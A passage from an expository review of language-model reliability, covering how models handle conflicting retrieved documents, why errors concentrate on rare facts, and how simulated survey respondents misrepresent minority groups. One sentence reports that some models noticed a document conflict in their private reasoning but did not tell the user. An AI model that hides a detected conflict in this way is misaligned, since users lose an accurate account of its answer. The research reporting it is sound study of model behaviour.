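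A persuasion score measures any change, including a move to an answer that the context did not suggest. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, contexts whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than the others on only 59% of the kinds of open question. A high susceptibility score is therefore better evidence that a model's prior is weak than that the model follows documents.

### Documents that may be right

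An experiment that uses only false documents can't show whether a model can tell true documents from false ones, since a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) avoided this problem in *ClashEval* by using both kinds. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records, and paired each with its source text and several altered versions of that text. The table covers the cases in which the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

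| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |

These models are all old by now, but they gave up correct answers far more often than they held on to wrong ones. For every 10 points of extra confidence they had without a document, their chance of following it fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. That change was in the right direction but apparently far too small, since raising *p* from 60% to 99% in the formula above cuts the odds in the document's favour by a factor of 66.

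As a simple correction, Wu and colleagues had the model keep its own answer if its confidence in that answer ranked higher than its confidence in the answer it gave when shown the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model kept its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

More recent models still adopt false answers from documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. In a multiple-choice version, the models usually adopted the false answer after reading a document written to support it. Only about a third of responses across the tests mentioned any conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

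The researchers also embedded such documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A model that could answer an exam question correctly therefore did not always flag a document that contradicted the answer. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned conflicts more often in their private reasoning than in the multiple-choice answers they gave the user, so they sometimes detected a conflict without reporting it.

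### Why a fixed level of trust fails

A developer might hope to find one setting that makes a model trust documents by the right amount. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no such setting exists. They score a system by the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with zero for declining to answer. If a share π of documents is right, and the right and wrong documents are otherwise of the same kind everywhere, the score of any fixed rule is

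score(π) = π × (score on right documents) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong documents)

A method's average score rises in a straight line with π, the share of documents that are right. In the tests, methods that mostly follow documents scored between 64 and 72 on right documents and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. If 70 and −65 are typical of the first group, its line crosses Astute RAG's where about two thirds of documents are right. Above that point it is better to follow documents, and below it to rely on memory. If π is known, a system can choose the better rule each time instead of using a fixed one.

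The strength of the disagreement doesn't indicate which side is right either. One method, AdaCAD, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. When the document was wrong, this weight averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if that answer was wrong too, so it provided almost no information about which to believe. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer without a document, AdaCAD produced a wrong answer from 69.7% of the wrong documents. The rate was lower without AdaCAD, at 19.9%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

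Pham Van and Tran's own system asks the model to write down what it knows before it answers, estimates how reliable each statement is, and lets the user set π. On questions Qwen3.5-35B could answer unaided, the notes alone raised the share of wrong documents for which it still gave the right answer from 8.2% to 67.0%. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models resist contradicting documents more after stating their own answer. A model may know enough to reject a document but fail to use that knowledge unless it is in the context.

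The researchers then tested their system on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were false, after registering their predictions. The system beat most rivals, but with Llama it lost to a method that ignores the document and often declines to answer. That method did much worse on the unaltered documents, as the straight-line argument implies. The system's confidence estimates also transferred badly. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

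### Passages on both sides

A search often returns documents that disagree with each other. Xie, Zhang and colleagues gave models one passage supporting the learned answer and one against it. GPT-4 kept its learned answer about 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but favouring the learned answer is not an error in itself, because two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave an ideal reasoner with the belief it started with.

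Other results are harder to defend. With two passages on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer 75% of the time, though the extra passages should also have cancelled each other out. Passage order mattered too. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence instead. In both cases, the models gave weight to a passage's position, which is not evidence of whether the passage is true.

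### Strong wrong priors and weak ones

A strong but wrong prior can lead a model to reject a true document. Suppose a country's prime minister has just lost office after ten years. Thousands of pages in the training text name the old prime minister, and a model gives that name a probability of 99%. One news article names the successor. If such articles are right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the successor only an 8% chance. Even an ideal reasoner would reject the true report unless it allowed for the age of its information. Augenstein's results on changeable facts suggest that models don't make this allowance well.

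It is unclear how often a model rejects a true document because it strongly favors a wrong answer. The models in ClashEval kept a wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases, but those cases include guesses as well as firmly held errors. Most of the other experiments used false documents, so they show how firmly a model holds a familiar answer rather than how it responds to a correction. Augenstein reports that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject documents, and that direct conflicts are rare in real search results.

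A model with a weak prior is easily swayed by the documents it is given. In one ClashEval example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document, and just as readily to 45 mg when given an altered one. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg. The model seems to have learned only the rough size of the dose, which would explain why it rejected gross errors but accepted a plausible one.

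Strong wrong priors and weak priors need different remedies. Telling the model to rely on the document can overcome a strong wrong prior, provided the document is right. When the prior is weak, the same instruction removes what little protection the model had against errors in the document, so its answers become only as accurate as the document. Asking the model to consult its own knowledge first does not help if it has none. On a set of housing law questions that Qwen, answering on its own, got wrong about 60% of the time, Pham Van and Tran's system scored 2.0, while the same model simply reading the document scored 11.4.

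On rare topics, the reliability of the source matters more than how readily the model follows it. A model that has learned little about a subject has few grounds for judging a claim implausible, so the user may get little warning that a document is false.

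## Why predictions are less reliable on rare topics

The argument's fourth premise is that models do worst on subjects their training text seldom covers. The size of this effect is less obvious than its direction, but two theoretical results suggest it can be large even in a model that fits its training text very well. One result concerns models that fall slightly short of the best possible fit, and the other concerns facts missing from the text.

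### How a small shortfall can fall on one task

A source's low prior weight, *w*, adds at most log(1/*w*) to the loss of an ideal predictor. This limit doesn't hold for real models, because they have a finite number of parameters and their training is imperfect.

Li and Teng calculated what such a shortfall can do to a single task. Let η be the model's extra log loss compared with the ideal predictor, summed over a whole sequence of text and averaged over all sequences. To measure error on a task, they compare the model's probabilities with the correct ones at each position, square the differences and add everything up. They prove that the total is never more than about

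1.1 × (log(1/*w*) + η/*w*)

The first term bounds the ideal predictor's error, and the second is the error the shortfall could add. The table uses η = 0.001 bits.

| Prior weight of the task | log(1/*w*) | η/*w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 |
| One in a million | 20 | 1,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the first term grows sixfold and the second grows by a factor of 100,000. A total of 1,000 is a very large error. A model that gives two outcomes equal chances when one is certain adds only 0.5 at each position, so it would take 2,000 such positions to reach 1,000.

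Li and Teng construct a bad case to show that the second term is unavoidable. For example, a task might always produce the same long string of 0s and 1s, with an opening that begins only one training sequence in a million. Suppose a model matches the ideal predictor except that, after this opening, it gives 0 and 1 equal chances for the next 1,000 symbols. This adds at most 1 bit of loss for each of those symbols, but the opening is so rare that the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.001 bits. On the rare task itself, however, the model's total squared error over the 1,000 symbols is 500.

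A developer who watches the average loss would hardly notice the error on a rare task. Li and Teng prove that the shortfall adds less than η to the average error when each task is weighted by its share of the training text. The rare task's error of 500 is weighted by one millionth, so it adds only 0.0005. A benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as the training text would miss the problem for the same reason. Li and Teng connect this to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average results while making results on rare classes worse.

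The theorem describes the worst case. Ordinary training does not specifically worsen predictions on rare openings, and weights learned from common text also help with similar rare text. But 0.001 bits over a whole sequence is a tiny shortfall, and the Qwen models in the coin-flip tests of Chlon and colleagues lost 0.01 to 0.04 bits on a single prediction. Real models could therefore make much larger errors on rare tasks than the table suggests, and training with log loss does little to correct those errors.

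Another of Li and Teng's theorems covers users whose needs differ from the training text. If no task is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the average extra error is at most of order log *C* + *C*η. This is a reason to add data for important rare tasks. If a developer devotes a share λ of the training text to them, the extra error on those tasks is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare they were before. For example, if η is 0.001 and a task made up a millionth of the text, raising its share to 1% cuts the second term from 1,000 to 0.1. The guarantee for the other tasks barely changes, since they keep 99% of their former weight.

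This calculation assumes that the model fits the new mixture as closely as the old one, and that the developer can get text that represents the rare tasks properly. Repeating the few existing documents raises their weight but adds no new facts.

### Facts that the text never mentions

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only guess those missing from its training text. Birthdays are an example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict another person's. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

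A method associated with Alan Turing estimates how often a fact missing from a model's training text will come up. The estimate is the share of observations that are the only one of their kind. For example, if 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher records belong to species she has seen exactly once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

Suppose the training text answers birthday questions 100 million times, and 20 million of those answers are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further questions of the same kind will then be about people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated base model states birthdays about as often as its training text does, so it guesses, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the share of facts that appear only once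 to derive a minimum error rate for base models, and Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

With these numbers, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 18%, after deductions for lucky guesses and sampling error. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that makes errors at most 20.1% of the time, so the best calibrated model can come close to this minimum. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, but their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text.

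The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so a model cannot work out an answer from other facts. Arithmetic is therefore exempt.
- There are many more plausible wrong answers than right ones.
- The training text contains no errors, and users ask about each subject as often as the text does. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where this assumption fails.
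- The model is calibrated, at least in a weak sense.

The minimum error rate doesn't hold without the last assumption. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes a mistake. The result therefore applies to base models, which training pushes towards calibration, but post-training can bring a model's error rate below the minimum.

Collecting more text may not lower the minimum either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. They add that their result doesn't explain errors about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Models have often invented titles too, and they suggest that one possible cause is limited capacity, the kind of shortfall Li and Teng analyse.

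Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used simple models that predict each item from the one before, trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rise was less than one for one, and calibration also got worse, which the theory allows for.

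Researchers fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies and repeated some of the examples. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it states them more often and guesses less. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, the same treatment increased false statements, but repeating examples at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%. Developers usually remove duplicates from their training text, which raises the share of facts seen once, but these results are too mixed to show that they should stop.

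### Early studies of exposure and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied models whose training text was public and measured how the number of relevant training documents affects accuracy. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The counts were rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question they were counted for.

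There is good evidence that models are less accurate on rare topics at least partly because they saw fewer relevant documents in training. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. When people answered one of the sets of questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on the rarest, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder.

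Collecting more web text seemed unlikely to help much, because the same facts tended to be common or rare in all five collections of text the researchers compared, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Making models larger helped, but slowly. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need a quadrillion weights or more to do well on questions about rare facts.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic about size in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, finding that larger models improved almost entirely on popular subjects. They wrote PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

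Researchers also found that when models lacked the answer to a question with few possible answers, such as what colour an object is, they often gave the most common one. These guesses are right for typical cases and wrong for unusual ones, so the errors consistently favour the common answer and don't average out. Sparse coverage of a topic in the training text can therefore make a model biased as well as inaccurate.

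Both teams found that retrieval, searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt, made accuracy depend less on exposure. With one retrieved paragraph, a model with 2.7 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 on PopQA's least popular subjects. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied a paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy was higher on rare questions than on common ones. Retrieval sometimes hurt large models on popular subjects, because a misleading passage could lead them to answer incorrectly when they would have been right without it. Mallen and colleagues got better results by searching only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold.

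### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Results have since changed with much larger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club. They tried to separate what a model has stored from what it can produce when asked.

To test storage, the researchers gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about it in another. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was usually right on at least one task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk). They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was usually right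 on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least viewed Wikipedia pages. The recall figures cover only facts the model had encoded.

| | Least viewed fifth of pages | Most viewed fifth of pages |
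|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models now fail on rare facts mainly because they cannot retrieve facts stored in their weights. Part of the gap between storage and recall may come from how the two are defined. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time, but all of four tests only 66% of the time, which looks like near-perfect storage and poor recall. The definitions probably exaggerate the gap, but they can't account for all of it, because real results on related questions are far from independent.

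Multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the answer, provide stronger support. When GPT-5 had to produce the answer itself, it scored 74% on reversed questions and 83% on direct ones. When the models in the study chose from a list of options, they did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, so they must have learned something about the connection in both directions.

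The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers value and often train on repeatedly. Even its least viewed pages probably get more weight in training than a local newspaper or an obituary, so the finding that leading models have stored nearly everything may not apply to facts that aren't in an encyclopedia.

### When sources disagree about a rare fact

A model can answer correctly and still omit part of what its training text contained. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, looking for pairs that give different answers to the same question, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They kept 1,094 questions for which other reputable sources supported both answers, and had 32 models answer them from memory. The table shows some of the results from this benchmark, ElephantBench.

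| Model | Gave both accounts | Gave one account | Gave neither, or included a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The leading models hardly ever failed completely, even on these obscure questions, but they left out one of the two accounts about half the time. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models gave at least one account far more often, though much of that gain came from answers that gave only one.

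Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that supported each account to see how these omissions related to exposure. When the more common account had more support, models were less likely to fail completely but more likely to give only one account. When the less common account had more support, they were more likely to give both. A one-standard-deviation increase in its support was associated with a 15-percentage-point rise in complete answers. The counts are only a proxy for what each model saw in training, and the results show an association rather than a cause.

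A model is sometimes right to leave out the less common account. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even well-supported accounts can repeat a mistake, and a model that drops a mistaken date describes the world more accurately. But the models seem to favour whichever account appears on more pages, and the number of pages is a poor guide to the truth when several copy from one source.

The results also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, complete answers were most common for people, organisations and events (38.7%), and much less common for government and civic affairs (12.0%) and consumer products and services (6.2%). Prices and vote counts matter to many people, but each one may appear on only a few pages.

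### Recent scores on difficult facts

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) created *SimpleQA Verified* by cleaning up a popular set of short factual questions from OpenAI. The original 4,326 questions included 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers kept 1,000 questions, favouring those that leading models got wrong. When they published the set in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.6 out of 100. The score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with its accuracy on the questions it attempts.

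In one step of this cleaning, Haas and colleagues removed every question that relied on a publisher whose technical settings tell AI companies not to use its pages. This eliminated 30% of the questions left at that stage. They explain that the answer to an obscure question may appear on very few websites, so one publisher's decision can take a fact out of the training text. Scores on the remaining questions don't reflect this problem.

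*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions that only an expert should be able to answer, in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no access to search and are instructed to answer only when confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36 at launch.

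Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both main score and accuracy. The table compares it with the model that had the highest main score at launch in November 2025, and with two models that led on accuracy in between. One of these, GPT-5.5, comes from an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. The percentage wrong is the percentage correct minus the main score.

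| Model | Main score | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Accuracy has more than doubled in about a year, and the share of wrong answers has fallen by more than half. These are large gains on difficult material if the questions stayed much the same. Most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge rather than more frequent declining. When Claude Opus 4.1 did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 49% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.2 the figure is about 57%, although the questions it misses are presumably harder.

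### What scale, reasoning, search and abstention leave

These results support the claim that the problem of rare topics is shrinking. Larger and better-trained models have learned far more rare facts than the early studies led people to expect. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of a quadrillion weights now looks much too pessimistic, although nobody has repeated their exact test on the leading models.

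However, a larger model cannot supply a fact that its training text lacks, and larger models are still less reliable on rare facts than on common ones. Combining different models doesn't fill all the gaps either. When Pan and colleagues took the best answer to each question from any of their 32 models, 18.8% of the answers still left out one account.

Reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that leading reasoning models had stored but could not produce directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored, and some of those successes may have been educated guesses. Reasoning takes extra computation, so a system needs a way to identify the questions that require it.

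Reasoning can lead a model to drop a less common account. On ElephantBench, reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. In two examples that Pan and colleagues examined, the model treated one account as the consensus and left the other out.

Search is the most direct remedy, because one good page can replace thousands of mentions in the training text. But it works only if someone has published the fact and the search tool can find and use the page. Kandpal and colleagues found that their search tool also did slightly worse on rare facts. Kandpal's and Mallen's experiments used old models and simple search tools, and current systems probably do better.

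Background knowledge matters for search as well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a field's terms and abbreviations to search it efficiently. It also needs some knowledge of the subject to reject a false page.

The remaining option is for a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure can expect to lose a point by answering:

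0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above a threshold set by the penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 50%. A model can therefore raise its expected score by answering when its estimated chance of being wrong is 40%, a risk that may be acceptable in a quiz but not for the dose of a drug.

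A model can avoid giving wrong answers by declining to answer, even if it knows little. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, at 1%. This very small model presumably declined nearly all of those questions. A more capable model that judged its own knowledge well would decline mostly on rare topics. Its users would get fewer false answers, but people who ask about those topics would still get less help than everyone else.

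## Predicting the opinions of under-represented groups

Political scientists and market researchers now use language models to simulate respondents in place of some interviews, and medical researchers simulate patients in a similar way. A model can decline to answer when it lacks a rare fact, but when a researcher asks it to complete a survey as a retired widow in Mexico, it nearly always gives an opinion. The wording of that opinion doesn't show whether the model has learned much about such people.

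### Answering as a member of a group

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, which they call silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many*. For each participant in a real survey, they wrote a short first-person description with lines such as "Racially, I am white. I am male." They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for".

They hoped to correct for the skew in who writes training text. Let *B* stand for a person's background and *V* for their vote. The overall prediction is an average over backgrounds:

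P(*V*) = sum over *B* of P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

The people who write internet text are not representative of voters, so the text gives the wrong distribution of backgrounds, P(*B*). But researchers can take P(*B*) from a representative survey and use the model only to estimate P(*V* | *B*), the probability of a vote given a background. If those estimates are right, their average across the surveyed backgrounds is right too, even if few members of each group wrote any of the training text.

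The conditional predictions rely on a line or two of description to move the model from a prior about people in general to the views of one group, and the training text may not connect that description well to those views. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, note that online text seldom identifies its author's demographic group. When a text does name a group, the writer may well be an outsider.

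Suppose that 70% of a group's members support a policy. Suppose also that members write 20% of the passages that name the group, while outsiders write the other 80% and portray members as supporting the policy in only 40% of their passages. A model that fits these passages perfectly will estimate support at 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%.

### Early results

Argyle and colleagues compared GPT-3's choices with the votes people reported in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The two matched for 85% to 89% of all respondents and for 97% of strong partisans. For people who leaned towards neither party, they matched only 59%, 62% and 53% of the time in the three elections, where chance would give about 50%. The descriptions given to GPT-3 included each person's party and ideology, which were often strong clues to how that person voted. For independents, the model had to rely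 more on details such as race, age and church attendance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied less than real ones and changed with the wording of the prompt.

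*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) summarises both studies and reports a larger test in Europe. (This is a different Wang from the critic of misportrayal.) The test used two small open models, 42 survey questions and respondents from 30 countries. When the description gave only age and gender, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52, but more detailed descriptions did not consistently improve the results. The models captured almost none of the differences between individuals within a country. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries gave better estimates of a country's average than any version of the simulation.

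Descriptions can also have too much influence. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 respondents using descriptions of real participants in the European Social Survey, including their personal values. The descriptions accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the simulated answers, they produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Values accounted for more than half of the variation due to descriptions in Gemini, about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini and about a third in people.

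These results go against the argument's third premise, that short contexts leave much of the prior in place. One statement about a person's values can move a model's answer much further than real answers justify. This may do little harm to estimates of a typical answer, since the simulated answers were closer to the typical answer for each description than the real participants' answers were. But the simulated answers correlated only weakly (0.28 and 0.26) with the answers of the people they were modelled on.

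In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) found an extreme case in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. They compared its estimates with a 2017 survey that asked Americans whether men and women are similar in their workplace abilities. Jev estimated that 61% of respondents saw them as similar, close to the survey's 63%. Among women who described themselves as having traditional values, it estimated 20%, but the survey figure was 62%.

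### Correct averages with the wrong groups

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured errors of this kind systematically. They used the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, with respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. Four questions covered happiness, political position, religious attendance and trust in other people. The researchers divided respondents into as many as 687 cells by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and compared real with simulated answers in each cell.

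They obtained simulated answers both from token probabilities and by sampling full answers. They tested original and fine-tuned versions of six open models, the older model Mixtral, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. This gave 164 combinations of model version, question and method, which they scored from 0 to 1 on three measures:

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between a cell's real and simulated answers. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference between the two shares of "yes".
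- **Amount of variation** compares the typical distance between two cells in the simulation with the typical distance in the survey. A model that halves or doubles the real differences scores 0.5.
- **Structure of variation** is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is 1 if the pairs of cells that differ most in the survey also differ most in the simulation, and the researchers count negative correlations as 0.

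The example below adapts one of theirs, using invented numbers. Three equally large groups say whether most people can be trusted.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average | Accuracy | Amount | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 40% | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Flat model | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.5 | 1 |
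| Swapping model | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |

All three models get the average exactly right, but each is wrong by 10 points about two of the groups. The swapping model also produces the right amount of variation, but it makes A and B the most different pair, when in the survey A and C are. An average can hide even larger errors about a small minority. A model could be 20 points wrong about a group that makes up 5% of the population and shift the overall figure by only one point.

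Across the 164 combinations, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of them. To see how much knowledge an accuracy of 0.83 requires, da Silva and colleagues calculated a baseline that predicts the survey's average answers for every cell, regardless of demographics. It matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 combinations. The baseline had an advantage because it was calculated from the survey's own answers, which the models had to predict. Even so, a predictor can score above 0.83 without any information about how groups differ.

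Most models made groups too similar. Without cultural fine-tuning, the current models' predictions varied too little between cells in 43 of 52 combinations and too much in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1, so models that were more sensitive to demographics seldom matched the real pattern of differences between groups.

The structure scores probably understate the models' accuracy. An average cell contains about 39 respondents, so the share of "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. Some of the survey's differences between cells are therefore due to chance, and even a perfect model would score below 1. Most of the models were also fairly small. GPT-5.6 Terra had a combined score (the cube root of the product of the three scores) of 0.73 on religious attendance. Its structure score there must have been at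 least 0.38, because the other two scores cannot exceed 1. Its combined scores on the remaining questions were only 0.27 to 0.42. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) also reports that samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human samples in a rarely studied national population.

*Population Fidelity* merges rare demographic combinations until each cell has at least 20 respondents, so the smallest groups do not appear in its results. *Missing the Margins* (2025), a review of research on how well models represent demographic groups, found that studies often omit details readers need to judge their claims.

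### Three explanations of the errors

Researchers disagree about why simulated groups go wrong, and their explanations lead to different expectations for minorities.

| Explanation | Expected error for a minority |
|---|---|
| Lean towards dominant views | Its answers move towards those of the dominant group, in much the same way on every topic |
| Flattening | Its members all sound alike, even if their average answer is right |
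| Machine bias | The direction of the error changes with the model and the topic |

The first explanation fits the early finding that models' answers resemble those of wealthier and more liberal Americans. It is also closest to the argument about training text, because it attributes the error to the people who wrote most of the text or rated the model's answers. If it were the full explanation, developers could correct the error by giving more weight to under-represented groups.

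Wang and colleagues tested for flattening with 3,200 human participants and four models, including GPT-4. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today, and collected 100 answers from each of 16 groups and from each model playing a member of that group. The models' answers were less diverse on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, the GPT models typically used only three. Models playing non-binary people often described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, while real participants disagreed about which pronouns to use and whom the term "non-binary" covers. Sampling with more randomness did not restore the missing range of views before the text became incoherent.

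In the same study, the researchers asked people to imitate members of other groups, then compared the models' answers with both these imitations and answers from the groups' own members. On the question about life in America, the answers models gave as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. One of these model answers, on immigration, began by explaining that the speaker could not see the border. For White people, the figure was 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. A group can therefore write a great deal of the training text and still have little influence on how models answer when told to play one of its members.

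Log loss is lowest when a model gives every answer its correct share, as the tea and coffee example showed, so it does not favour uniform answers. Wang and colleagues blame flattening on log loss, which they say rewards the most likely output, but all four models had also received further training after the base stage. This training can narrow a model's answers, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from others.

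Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues proposed the third explanation in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025). They found that a model's answers on a topic are strongly biased and vary little, and the bias changes randomly from topic to topic. An abstract of the study, reprinted in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), attributes most of the error to the nature of current models rather than to their training data alone.

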